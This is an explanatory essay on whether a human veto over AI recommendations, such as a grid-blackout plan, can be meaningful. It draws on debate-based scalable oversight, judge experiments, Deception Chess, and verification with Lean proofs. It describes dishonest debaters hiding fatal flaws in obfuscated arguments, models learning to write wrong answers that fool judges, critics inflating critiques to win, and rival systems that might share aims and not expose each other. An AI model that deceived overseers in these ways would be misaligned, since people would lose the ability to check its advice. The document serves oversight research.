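Garber and colleagues also caution that the payoffs a machine maximises may not capture everything people care about, so the best arrangement by those payoffs may not be the best one for people. A citizen might want a human to have the final say over a blackout even if this made the average outcome slightly worse, and a calculation that counted only hours without power would leave out that preference.

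### Refusing in favour of a known default

Someone who cannot judge a plan may still know that doing nothing is tolerable. Suppose software recommends that a water company switch to a new purification chemical that no human chemist fully understands. The company's water already passes every safety test. If the manager refuses, the town keeps drinking safe water and perhaps pays a little more for it. She can work out the most the town could lose if she refuses, even though she cannot do the same for approving the switch.

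Her refusal is also easy to reverse. If better evidence arrives next year, she can approve the chemical then, but she could not undo a year of poisoning. She would probably turn down some excellent ideas, but a town with good water can do without them.

The off-switch game builds in this advantage by setting the value of switching off at a known 0. In Garber and colleagues' general model, the value of refusing can depend on circumstances that neither side fully knows, although it is 0 in the file example. The value of the grid official's refusal is uncertain because leaving the region connected does no harm if the warning is false but may let the intruders do enormous damage if it is true.

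Suppose cutting off the region works and does 2 units of harm whether or not the attack is real, while refusing does no harm if the alarm is false and 10 units if it is real. She should approve if the chance of a real attack is above 20%. To choose well, she has to estimate that chance, and most of her evidence comes from the software. Knowing the default does not help her here, because she does not know what it will lead to.

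A government can make refusal safer by preparing a fallback before an emergency. Engineers might plan a partial shutdown that would cause a loss of 1 in a false alarm and 3 in a real attack. If the official chose this and the attack was real, she would lose 1 more than by cutting off the whole region, instead of the 8 more she would lose by refusing with no fallback. She would need to approve the full blackout only if she thought a real attack was more likely than not. She would still need some idea of the odds, but a mistake about them would matter far less. The fallback has to come from people who understand the grid and have time to test it, because she could not evaluate one that the same software designed that night.

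A rival can make the default worse too. Suppose two hostile countries each consider letting software launch cyberattacks without waiting for a person. If both refuse, each gets 0. If only one approves, it gains 2 and the other loses 5. If both approve, each loses 3. Each country does better by approving, whatever the other does, so both approve and lose 3. A leader who understood this perfectly would still approve if she could not influence her rival.

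Her veto could help if it were part of an agreement. If each country could verify that the other kept a human in the loop, and would remove its own if the other did, refusing would lead to 0 for both instead of −3. Without such an agreement, she should at least ask how anyone knows that the rival is about to act. An adviser that seeks approval has a reason to exaggerate this threat, and an official who would never accept a plan without an explanation might still believe, without one, that the rival will carry out a similar plan first.

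Waiting is sometimes much safer than it looks, as it may be for a president whose submarines and bombers would survive an attack. Whether waiting is tolerable can therefore depend on expensive preparations that have nothing to do with her ability to judge advice.

### What delay and exposure are worth

A required signature takes time, and during that time other people may find out what is about to happen. Suppose a grid official must sign off on a blackout that software has recommended. She may not know that a hospital's generator is broken, but the staff there do. If the rules made her notify every hospital in the region two hours before a planned blackout, someone at that hospital could call her. The signature also leaves a record, which investigators can use later to work out how often the software was right.

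Suppose again that a plan is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, and the official would approve it unless someone objected. If people who hear about it stop a quarter of the bad plans and none of the good ones, the average value rises from 0.2 to 0.3, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces that value by less than 0.1. If they also stop a tenth of the good plans, the average rises only to 0.24, and the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the value by less than 0.04.

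Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz have proposed similar protections for people affected by algorithms. As Danaher describes their scheme, people would learn that an algorithm had singled them out, could see the evidence and logic behind the decision, and could appeal to an impartial judge. Danaher objects that judges would need experts to explain the system and would rarely have the confidence to challenge those experts. That problem is serious when the dispute is about how an algorithm weighs thousands of factors, but less serious when someone can show that the algorithm has misidentified her as another person with the same name.

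The official needs a veto so that she can act on objections. Publishing each plan and waiting two hours before carrying it out doesn't obviously require one, since a computer could do both. But when the hospital rings, somebody has to be able to stop the plan, have the software take the generator into account, or give the engineers another hour. The official can do this without understanding the whole plan, though she does have to tell a serious objection from a frivolous one.

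The delay for human approval also has to be long enough for other people to respond. If an official signs a plan within ten seconds of receiving it, the record will show that a human approved it, but nobody else will have had a chance to object. Organisations could set a minimum waiting time for actions they cannot reverse, and let the official shorten it only if she gives a reason.

This protection weakens as speed becomes more important. If waiting reduces the outcome's value by c, asking the human in the earlier example yields 0.6 − e − c, so asking is worthwhile only if e + c is below 0.4. An official who errs 20% of the time is worth asking only if the delay loses less than 0.2. When two aircraft are seconds from colliding, waiting loses nearly everything at stake.

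Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that airline pilots are supposed to defer to their plane's collision avoidance system in split-second emergencies. A pilot can still override it, for example when the pilot of the other plane is obviously overriding theirs. Pilots can use this narrow power to refuse based on something they can see, without having to calculate the flight paths better than the system does.

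Pilots also have a duty to check beforehand, or have someone else check, that the system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who fails to do this may be responsible for a collision they could no longer prevent when it happened. Pilots in turn rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, who may be responsible instead if they did their work badly. Human control in this case comes mostly from decisions people made when they had time to think.

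Software that defends a power grid could work similarly. Officials might let it isolate a substation within seconds, because engineers can reconnect it within minutes, but require a signature before it blacks out a region. An attacker who knows that the signature takes ten minutes will try to do the damage before then, so the automatic measures would have to hold off the attack for at least that long.

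If they did, the official could spend the ten minutes asking other people whether anything was wrong with the plan. How much this helped would depend on whether they could find a fault in it. Hospitals and engineers could report local problems, but if the mistake was in the software's interpretation of the attack, perhaps only another AI system could find it in time.

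## The case that rival AI systems can inform the veto

An official who cannot judge a plan may still be able to judge a dispute about one step of it. Researchers in scalable oversight hope to use this by having a second AI system look for faults in the first one's recommendation. The official would decide which system was right on a point small enough for her to check, and use that to decide whether to veto the recommendation.

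### From a critique to a debate

Suppose the grid software recommends cutting off the northern region because someone used an engineer's account to send commands to the circuit breakers at a substation. A rival system analyzes the same logs and generates an objection the official might never have thought of, that the commands were part of a routine test.

The simplest way to use a rival system is to have it write a single critique of the recommendation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies in which critiques written by AI models helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. But the models sometimes reported flaws that did not exist. An official who could not tell real flaws from invented ones would veto good plans along with bad ones.

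She therefore needs to hear the software's answer. It replies that the test was at a different substation, and the rival responds that the maintenance schedule lists this one. The two systems now disagree about a single line in the schedule, which she can read. If the rival is right, she refuses the recommendation, although she still does not know how to analyse an attack on a power grid.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a procedure called debate, in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, until a person decides which of them said the most useful true things. One system wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about a large change to a computer program.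 The dispute narrows to which version of a software library the company is running, which the judge can look up without reading the program.

A judge can settle the whole question by ruling on one step, because debaters are not allowed to abandon a losing argument for a new one. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice switched to Hawaii instead of defending Alaska, she would lose.

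This rule suits some disputes better than others. If the grid software had found nine other suspicious logins, the official would be wrong to dismiss the attack just because one of the ten had an innocent explanation. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that a rival can attack a weak point only if its opponent has overstated it. They add that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

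They also intended debate mainly for training. Developers would run many debates, reward the winners, and release a system that had learned to give answers a rival could not defeat. The official might then see only the answer, in which case she would be trusting how the developers had trained the system, with no rival to inform her veto.

If she did have a live rival, she would be better off than most people who take advice from AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in what researchers call a consultancy. In a consultancy, one system argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. Most experiments on debate use this setup as the baseline.

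### What a limited judge could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues proved how much debate could add under ideal conditions. They replaced the human judge with a computer program, H, which must run in polynomial time. Its running time can therefore grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, so it cannot search through an enormous number of possibilities. In the table, q is the question, x is a claim by one debater and y is the other's reply. ∃x means "there is some x" and ∀y means "for every y".

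| What the judge hears | When the answer is yes | Class of questions it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | H(q) | P |
| One claim | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| A claim and a reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A long exchange | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

In the third row, for example, the answer is yes if the first debater can make a claim that survives every possible reply. In the last row, the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE contains every question a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, including who would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

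Counting prime numbers illustrates how this works. Suppose one AI system, Alice, gives a false total for the primes below one million. She must also say how many there are in each half of the range. Her two numbers have to add up to her total, so at least one is false, and a rival system, Bob, points to it. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about twenty divisions they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done some addition and one test instead of a million tests.

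The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly. Bob must always know which half is false, so Irving and colleagues give the debaters unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge applies H without mistakes, but a person may carry out a check incorrectly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

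Debaters must also be unable to fake the facts they reveal. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever shows the coin. When the grid official opens the maintenance schedule, she is trusting that neither the intruders nor the software has altered it. The dispute also has to narrow to something she can judge. If it ended with the two systems disagreeing about whether a surge would die out within four seconds, she would be no better off.

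How much debate between AI systems helps human judges depends largely on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues make it their central claim that lying is harder, and say that only experiments can settle the matter. They ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits, using an image classifier as the judge. When the classifier saw six random pixels from each picture, it identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. When an honest player and a liar each named a digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

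The liar did much better when it did not have to name its digit in advance, and accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4%. An organisation could apply this by requiring the grid software to commit to one account of the attack before the rival responds. But the players in the experiment could not fake a pixel, and they argued about something much simpler than an attack.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

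Bob won the argument about prime numbers because he always knew where Alice's error was. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano ran debates with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Researchers now call these obfuscated arguments, and Barnes and Christiano had no fix for them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a debate about a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that each range contains none. The opponent knows that a factor exists but can only guess which range to challenge.

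The grid software could do something similar with a plan to restart the northern region in 1,000 steps, claiming that every step is safe. Suppose exactly one step is unsafe. The whole plan fails when the rival runs it in a simulator, but the rival cannot tell which step is unsafe. If it has to challenge one step, it will pick a safe one 999 times out of 1,000, and the official will approve a bad plan. The rival could show her the simulation, but she would then have to judge whether it was accurate.

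Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that the rival does not have to find the flaw. The software acts as the prover and divides its claim into smaller ones. The rival acts as the estimator and estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover then picks one of these estimates and labels it too high or too low. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover gains in proportion to the estimate's error if it was right about the direction, and loses if it was wrong.

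In a simplified version with one round, the rival claims that one step of the restart plan is unsafe but gives every step a 99.9% chance of being safe. If the software picks a step at random and says that 99.9% is too low, it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so on average it gains nothing. It could do better by picking the faulty step and saying that the estimate was too high, but that would reveal the flaw.

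Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can avoid losing on average to any dishonest prover without needing much more computing power than the prover. This is practical only if the prover divides each claim into a few parts, because their bound on the estimator's computing includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts. When q is ten, that factor exceeds a billion.

The protocol also rejects some sound arguments. An honest prover is sure of winning only if its argument is stable, which means small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, if each part has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε probability of changing. The protocol is most useful when ρ is small.

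If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, for example, ρ is 4, because a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to erase the majority. If a plan has 1,000 steps that must all be safe, ρ is 1,000, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of error in each step can be enough to guarantee that the plan fails. The protocol may therefore help the official decide whether many separate pieces of evidence point to an attack, but it helps much less with a restart plan that one error would ruin.

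These results remain theoretical, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with AI systems to later work. Even the theory was hard to check. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the six authors found and corrected the error.

### Debates with human judges

In the best-known early experiments, the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that judges did better with debate than with consultancy in this arrangement, and Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger AI models helped weaker judges. But when Kenton and colleagues let judges see everything in another 2024 study, the judges did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

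Elasky and colleagues conclude that some of the early gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, which is different from helping the judge check an answer. The grid official already has access to the logs but lacks the knowledge to interpret them, so finding evidence for her would not solve her problem.

A newer experiment, with no hidden passage, comes closer to her situation. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge statements about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. One subject was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use. Each person chose between a true and a false statement. People in the debate group then read two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 arguing for opposite sides, each taking three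 turns of at most 100 words, and chose again.

Carro and colleagues also tested Irving and colleagues' worry that people will not give up a false belief however good the argument against it. They arranged the groups so that about half the judges started with a false general belief about the subject. After the debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, where a single copy of the model argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

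This is encouraging evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is not much better than chance. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If all 92 had answered by tossing a coin, at least 53 would have been right about one time in eleven. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

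An official who judged this badly might be better off without a veto. In the earlier example, where 60% of plans are good and a bad plan loses as much as a good one gains, review helps only if the reviewer errs less than 40% of the time. Carro and colleagues' judges erred 42.4% of the time after a debate. At that error rate, the average value of a plan would be about 0.18 with review, compared with 0.20 if every plan were approved.

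Groups of judges did better than individuals. Carro and colleagues recalculated the results as if several judges had voted, giving more weight to the more confident ones. Accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. In the same example, a group that accurate would raise the average value to about 0.25. Letting judges discuss the debate added nothing, so a ministry with several qualified officials might do best to have them read the debate separately and vote.

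The judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate, 75% were right, compared with 61% of all judges. Only about 28% of judgements reached that level of confidence, so an official who acted only when she felt that sure would leave most disputes unsettled.

These judges were members of the public with no expertise in the subjects, and the grid official would know more about her grid than they knew about mirror life. But nobody had trained the debaters specifically to win over the judges, and a dishonest system with more at stake might be harder to beat.

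### Debates with AI judges

Researchers often use a weaker AI model as the judge instead of a person. This lets them run thousands of debates, and developers who train systems through debate will probably need AI judges for most of the debates. Using a weaker model also gives some indication of what happens when a judge is less capable than the debaters.

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a weaker model judged whether a stronger model had solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. In consultancy, the stronger model defended its answer alone, while in debate, another copy of it acted as a critic and could agree or disagree.

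Debate improved the judge's decisions in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those pairs, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected right answers about as often as before. An official needs this kind of improvement because it would let her veto more of the bad recommendations without vetoing more of the good ones. In the other two pairs, debate had no measurable effect.

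Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the pairs. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one unsuccessful pair, reviewers found that the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct decisions without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The judge had started summarising the argument instead of working through the problem. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs, but an organisation could test whether its own officials also check less when they have a critic.

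A single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made almost no difference. Reading one critique would suit an official with twenty minutes, but one may be enough only if the critics are honest. The critics in these experiments seldom invented objections to correct answers, and when they erred, they mostly approved wrong ones. If a rival system did invent an objection, the official would still need the software's reply.

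Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate as part of training. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker model, the judge, accepted its solution. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when it was trained with the correct answers.

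The critic could also learn to fool the judge. In preliminary runs with no limit on length, it wrote longer critiques until it won almost every time, so it must have been defeating correct solutions as well. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with limits of up to 150 words, although these left critics less room to explain a complicated flaw. An official who relied on a critic like the one in the preliminary runs would refuse nearly everything it attacked, making her veto as bad as a random one.

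The benefit of debate can also disappear when the judge is too weak. Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges. After reading the debates, the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% accuracy, while the more capable GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Several other models showed no clear change.

Engels and colleagues studied this gap more systematically in 2025, using four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. They measured capability with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given gap in ratings, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. Stronger systems are better critics, but their answers are also harder to criticise. A ministry could therefore find that debate works much less well with next year's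 software than with this year's, unless its judges improve too.

### Rivals that make the same mistake

A rival can expose an error only if it does not make the same one. Suppose the rival shares half of the software's errors because both systems were trained on the same data, and it catches 80% of the rest. It will catch only 40% of all the software's errors. When both systems get a plan wrong and the rival raises no objection, the official may feel reassured about that plan.

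Carro and colleagues tested a simple form of shared error. They formed panels of three or seven AI judges and instructed some to hold a false belief about the subject. When the judges were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and most held the false belief, a majority vote kept the mistake. Using seven judges instead of three made no reliable difference.

Discussion did not help these identical judges either. In panels of three, minority members who started with the correct answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while those who started with the wrong answer switched to the correct one only 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed when the panels contained different models. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of seven identical judges fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%.

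This is a reason to choose a rival from a different developer. But the researchers also told the mixed panels to take on different personalities, so the experiment cannot show which kind of variety helped. They had planted the false beliefs themselves and knew where to look for them, whereas two systems with similar training may share errors that nobody has noticed.

Even rivals with different information may have reason not to expose each other. Debate rewards a system for defeating its opponent, but if both systems had learned to prefer a blackout for reasons of their own, the official might hear only a few harmless disagreements.

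### Deception Chess

Researchers could score the judges in these experiments only because the questions, which were about a passage, a scientific fact or a problem with a solution, had known answers. None concerned a plan whose effects were beyond human knowledge. Chess experiments do not test such plans either, but they can test advice that is hard for the player to judge, because researchers can use a strong program to check afterwards whether a move was good.

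Zane (2023), in *Deception Chess*, reports a game that tried this. Alex, a weak player, took advice from three stronger players in a game against a computer. One adviser was honest, and the other two were secretly trying to make him lose. Alex knew some of them were lying but not which. He chose every move himself, so he had more power than a veto holder.

Alex won, and said the advisers had suggested good moves he would never have considered. Judging these moves was much easier for him than finding them. He concentrated on whether a move looked safe rather than on who was lying. At the end, he was 70% confident that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser.

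This would be a hopeful result for the official, who also needs good decisions more than she needs to identify a liar. But the deceivers played their part badly. They gave mostly good advice in the first half of the game to gain Alex's trust, and then the computer made several mistakes and lost before they could do much damage. On move 21, the honest adviser supported a queen move that was a serious mistake. One deceiver argued against it by inventing a risk that the queen might get trapped. The risk turned out to be real, so the warning helped Alex.

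A second game had the opposite result. The player was new to chess, and the gap in skill between him and his advisers was wider. The advisers could discuss only a move or two ahead with him, so they argued mostly from general principles, and the honest one struggled to show why his principles mattered more. With time running out, the player followed a deceiver's advice and captured a rook, although the honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder. The player lost soon afterwards.

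Zane thought that the second player's confusion about chess notation and the short time limit had distorted the result. One reader replied that a real person taking advice from AI would also be confused and short of time, and that good advisers should be able to handle the confusion. Both have a point. If the player misread the notation, he could have lost even with three honest advisers, so an experiment would need some games with only honest advisers for comparison.

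Zane organised only these two games, and the players, opponents and advisers all changed between them. One win and one loss would be unsurprising whether honest advisers usually succeeded or usually failed. The advisers were also amateurs, much weaker than the best human players and weaker still than the best programs.

A related forum post, *AI debate* (2023), gave readers written arguments for different moves and asked them to choose. In one position, all three readers who named a move picked the weaker one, although the author admitted the two moves were close in strength. Several readers said they could not follow the longer sequences of moves the argument depended on.

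In another position, a reader could question both advisers. He hid some of his own analysis and bluffed about his planned move, hoping to catch one of them in a lie. He ended up trusting the deceptive adviser with 75% confidence and chose a blunder that turned a winning position into a losing one. The honest adviser could have exposed the mistake if the reader had asked about the right reply, but he never thought to ask. Afterwards he followed a computer's analysis for six moves by each side and still could not see why his opponent was winning.

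## Whether checking a recommendation is easier than producing it

A rival AI system can inform an official's veto only if she can check the point on which the two systems disagree. The four positions therefore differ first on whether checking a recommendation is easier than producing it. If checking is no easier, the people who call her veto empty are mostly right, and she has to rely on the adviser's record or on a default she knows is safe.

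### Sudoku, sand and programs that never stop

Yudkowsky argued that nobody can tell from reading a superhuman plan whether its effects would be good. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped invent debate, replied in 2022 that this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that in research and engineering, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

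Some tasks are easier to check than to do. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a Sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. A team of engineers may need years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but people can quickly see whether the site works.

Readers of Christiano's reply offered cases where checking is harder. One cited Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years before one of them found the mistake. Another reader thought expertise was as hard to check as to acquire, because most of the difficulty lies in knowing which questions to ask.

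John Wentworth, another safety researcher, argued against the general claim later that year in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks the intuition comes from NP, a class of problems in computer science, such as Sudoku, whose solutions are easy to check. Checking is probably easier than solving within this class, but only because the class leaves out problems whose solutions are hard to check.

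His counterexample, in which checking is harder than producing, concerns whether a computer program stops or runs for ever. It is easy to write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops.

One commenter, defending Christiano's view, doubted that this mattered for delegating work. If a customer asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.000001 inches, she can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Someone who wants a program that stops can likewise send back any program that does not obviously stop.

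Checking works less well when the proposer wants to fool the reviewer, because the proposer would look for a plan that seems obviously fine and isn't. The reviewer has to rule out every possible flaw, while the proposer has to hide only one. For the same reason, writing secure software is easier than confirming that somebody else's software is secure. Critics in the same discussion added that reviewing scientific papers seems easy partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a mistake meant a death sentence.

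The defender answered that nobody would then feel competent to write papers either, and that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. A reviewer also doesn't have to find the flaw alone. Confirming a security hole is usually easy once somebody has pointed it out, which is the hope behind debate. Another commenter was unconvinced, because people could keep fixing reported faults and still have no reason to believe that none remained.

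Both sides are right about different tasks. Confirming a fault that somebody has pointed out is often easy, but confirming that no fault exists is often very hard. Easy checking therefore helps the official more when she refuses a plan, which takes only one serious fault, than when she approves it, which takes confidence that there is none.

A reviewer should send back whatever she cannot check only when what happens without an approved recommendation is tolerable. A one-in-three chance of catching fraud may keep a contractor honest over a hundred jobs, but it is poor protection against a single plan that could kill thousands.

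In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth writes that if he assumed that checking solutions is generally easy, his views about AI would mostly match what he takes Christiano's to be. Christiano's defenders object that this overstates Christiano's position, since he accepts that some things are hard to check.

### Experience up to 2026

A writer who is not an alignment researcher reread Yudkowsky's list in 2026 and concluded that Christiano's predictions had held up better over the previous four years. The writer called it straightforwardly wrong that people could follow a system's plans only if the system were weaker than they were. AI systems were already much better than the writer at finding security holes, and could quickly read an application's entire source code and test dozens of unusual cases. Yet as of about April 2026, the writer would have understood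 almost everything they did if they had described each step.

This is good evidence about systems that outdo people by working faster and longer, but weaker evidence about systems that know things people do not, which worried Yudkowsky more.

Commenters made a similar objection. One gave the example of a design for microscopic machines that would destroy the chips used to train AI. People might need months or years to understand the design well enough to be sure the machines would not also attack humans or the AI's off switch. Another suggested that the danger could stay near zero for several generations of models and then rise sharply, so good experience with one generation would be weak evidence about the next. The reviewer's test also assumes that the system describes its steps honestly.

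A further objection was that developers can more easily train a system on tasks with answers they can check, because they can reward the right ones automatically. AI systems may therefore become superhuman first at work that people can verify. The commenter thought this would be mostly bad news, even though it would help anyone holding a veto, because research on making AI safe is hard to verify.

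### Proofs that a small program can check

By October 2026, AI systems were writing mathematics that some mathematicians could not follow. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that a colleague of mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the manuscript on a favourite problem. Another mathematician said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them.

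Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A Lean proof breaks an argument into steps small enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel rejects the proof if any step violates the rules of logic. This check doesn't depend on understanding why the proof works, or on whether the author was a student, a genius or a deceptive machine.

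Authors can write "sorry" in place of a missing step in a Lean proof, so readers can count the gaps. In August, OpenAI released solutions to ten older problems, with a 249-page manuscript and accompanying Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean proofs had no gaps.

The kernel guarantees that the conclusion, as written in Lean, follows from the definitions and assumptions written there. A person still has to read that conclusion and those definitions. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone wrote it in Lean but mistakenly defined a prime as any odd number. The proof would be short, because every even number is 1 plus another odd number. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the result would not be about primes. Someone who read the definition would notice the mistake within a minute, without looking at the proof.

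A real mismatch came to light the day OpenAI released the manuscripts. In September the company had published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Readers who trusted the paper because of the Lean proof would have been relying on a check of a different argument.

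Even so, this is the best case for Christiano. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the Navier-Stokes solution and that formalising and verifying it took 17 hours. Machines also did the formalising and verifying, so a person only has to read the statement and its definitions. That may take real expertise, but far less than finding the proof.

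Most of the main October results lacked the guarantee of a Lean proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the share that had one at about 42%. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of release. A sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised fourteen others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions or citations.

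Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but that some proofs would contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He was worried about the results without a Lean proof. OpenAI describes the collection as raw research data. It consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the results, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) points out that the consultation was not an endorsement of the proofs.

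Until somebody checks them, the unformalised results are claims by a capable system with an unknown error rate. Experts can check them by hand, but slowly. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) acknowledged that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In late October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof of a result on Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Five physicists are holding the proof back until they are convinced that it is correct. They can wait because the delay does no serious harm.

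An official could hold a meaningful veto over an adviser like this one, however superior it was, by accepting only results that came with a Lean proof of a statement she had read. She would then have what Aghion and Tirole call hard information. But the recommendation to cut off the northern region depends on facts that Lean cannot prove. The software might prove that its switching sequence never overloads a line in a mathematical model of the grid, but not that the model matches the real cables or that the intruders are there.

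### Tests that sample behaviour

Most software and machinery has no such proof, so engineers test it. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs. Trying a billion pairs every second would take almost 600 years, so testers try a sample. If a program fails on one input in a thousand, 5,000 random tests will miss the fault less than 1% of the time. But they will almost certainly miss a fault that appears for only one pair of numbers, and someone hiding a fault on purpose would design it that way.

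Testers also miss conditions that they never thought of. Suppose engineers run the grid software's restart plan through 1,000 simulated storms and it works in all of them. If the simulator leaves out the phone masts that repair crews depend on, the engineers will not discover that the plan cuts off power to the masts, however many storms they simulate. Similarly, users of Wei's website can see that their photographs load, but not that a stranger can read their messages.

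To get a formal proof that the software does what she wants, a buyer would first have to state exactly what she wants. She may not know, and stating it can take as much work as writing the code. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, adds that provable software is unlikely to outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

Engineers make up for much of this by testing a design before use, so they lose only a prototype if it fails and can try again. They also restrict what they have to check. Many websites make users post in a simpler format than raw HTML, the code web pages are written in, because harmful HTML can be hard to tell from harmless HTML and the simpler format lets users do less damage. An official could similarly require the grid software to choose among switching operations that engineers had already tested, though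 this would rule out any plan that needed a new one.

### Decisions that nobody can rerun

The important consequences of a war plan or a change in interest rates arrive after the decision, and nobody can go back and try the alternative. If the official blacks out the region and the intruders do no damage, the plan may have stopped them, or they may never have intended to do any. Investigators might later find the intruders' software, but they could not test what would have happened if the power had stayed on.

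People can check parts of a military plan, such as its arithmetic. But if the plan also depends on how an enemy will react, and nobody can test that, its success remains in doubt even if it passes every other check.

A recommendation to launch nuclear weapons combines claims that differ widely in how well people can check them:

| Claim | How people can check it | When they can do so |
|---|---|---|
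| The order comes from the president | Compare codes | Before launch, within minutes |
| Missiles are on their way | Compare satellite and radar data | By about minute 15 |
| The strike would destroy its targets | Test missiles and model the damage | In peacetime, and only in part |
| The enemy would stop after a limited reply | No adequate test exists | After the decision, if ever |

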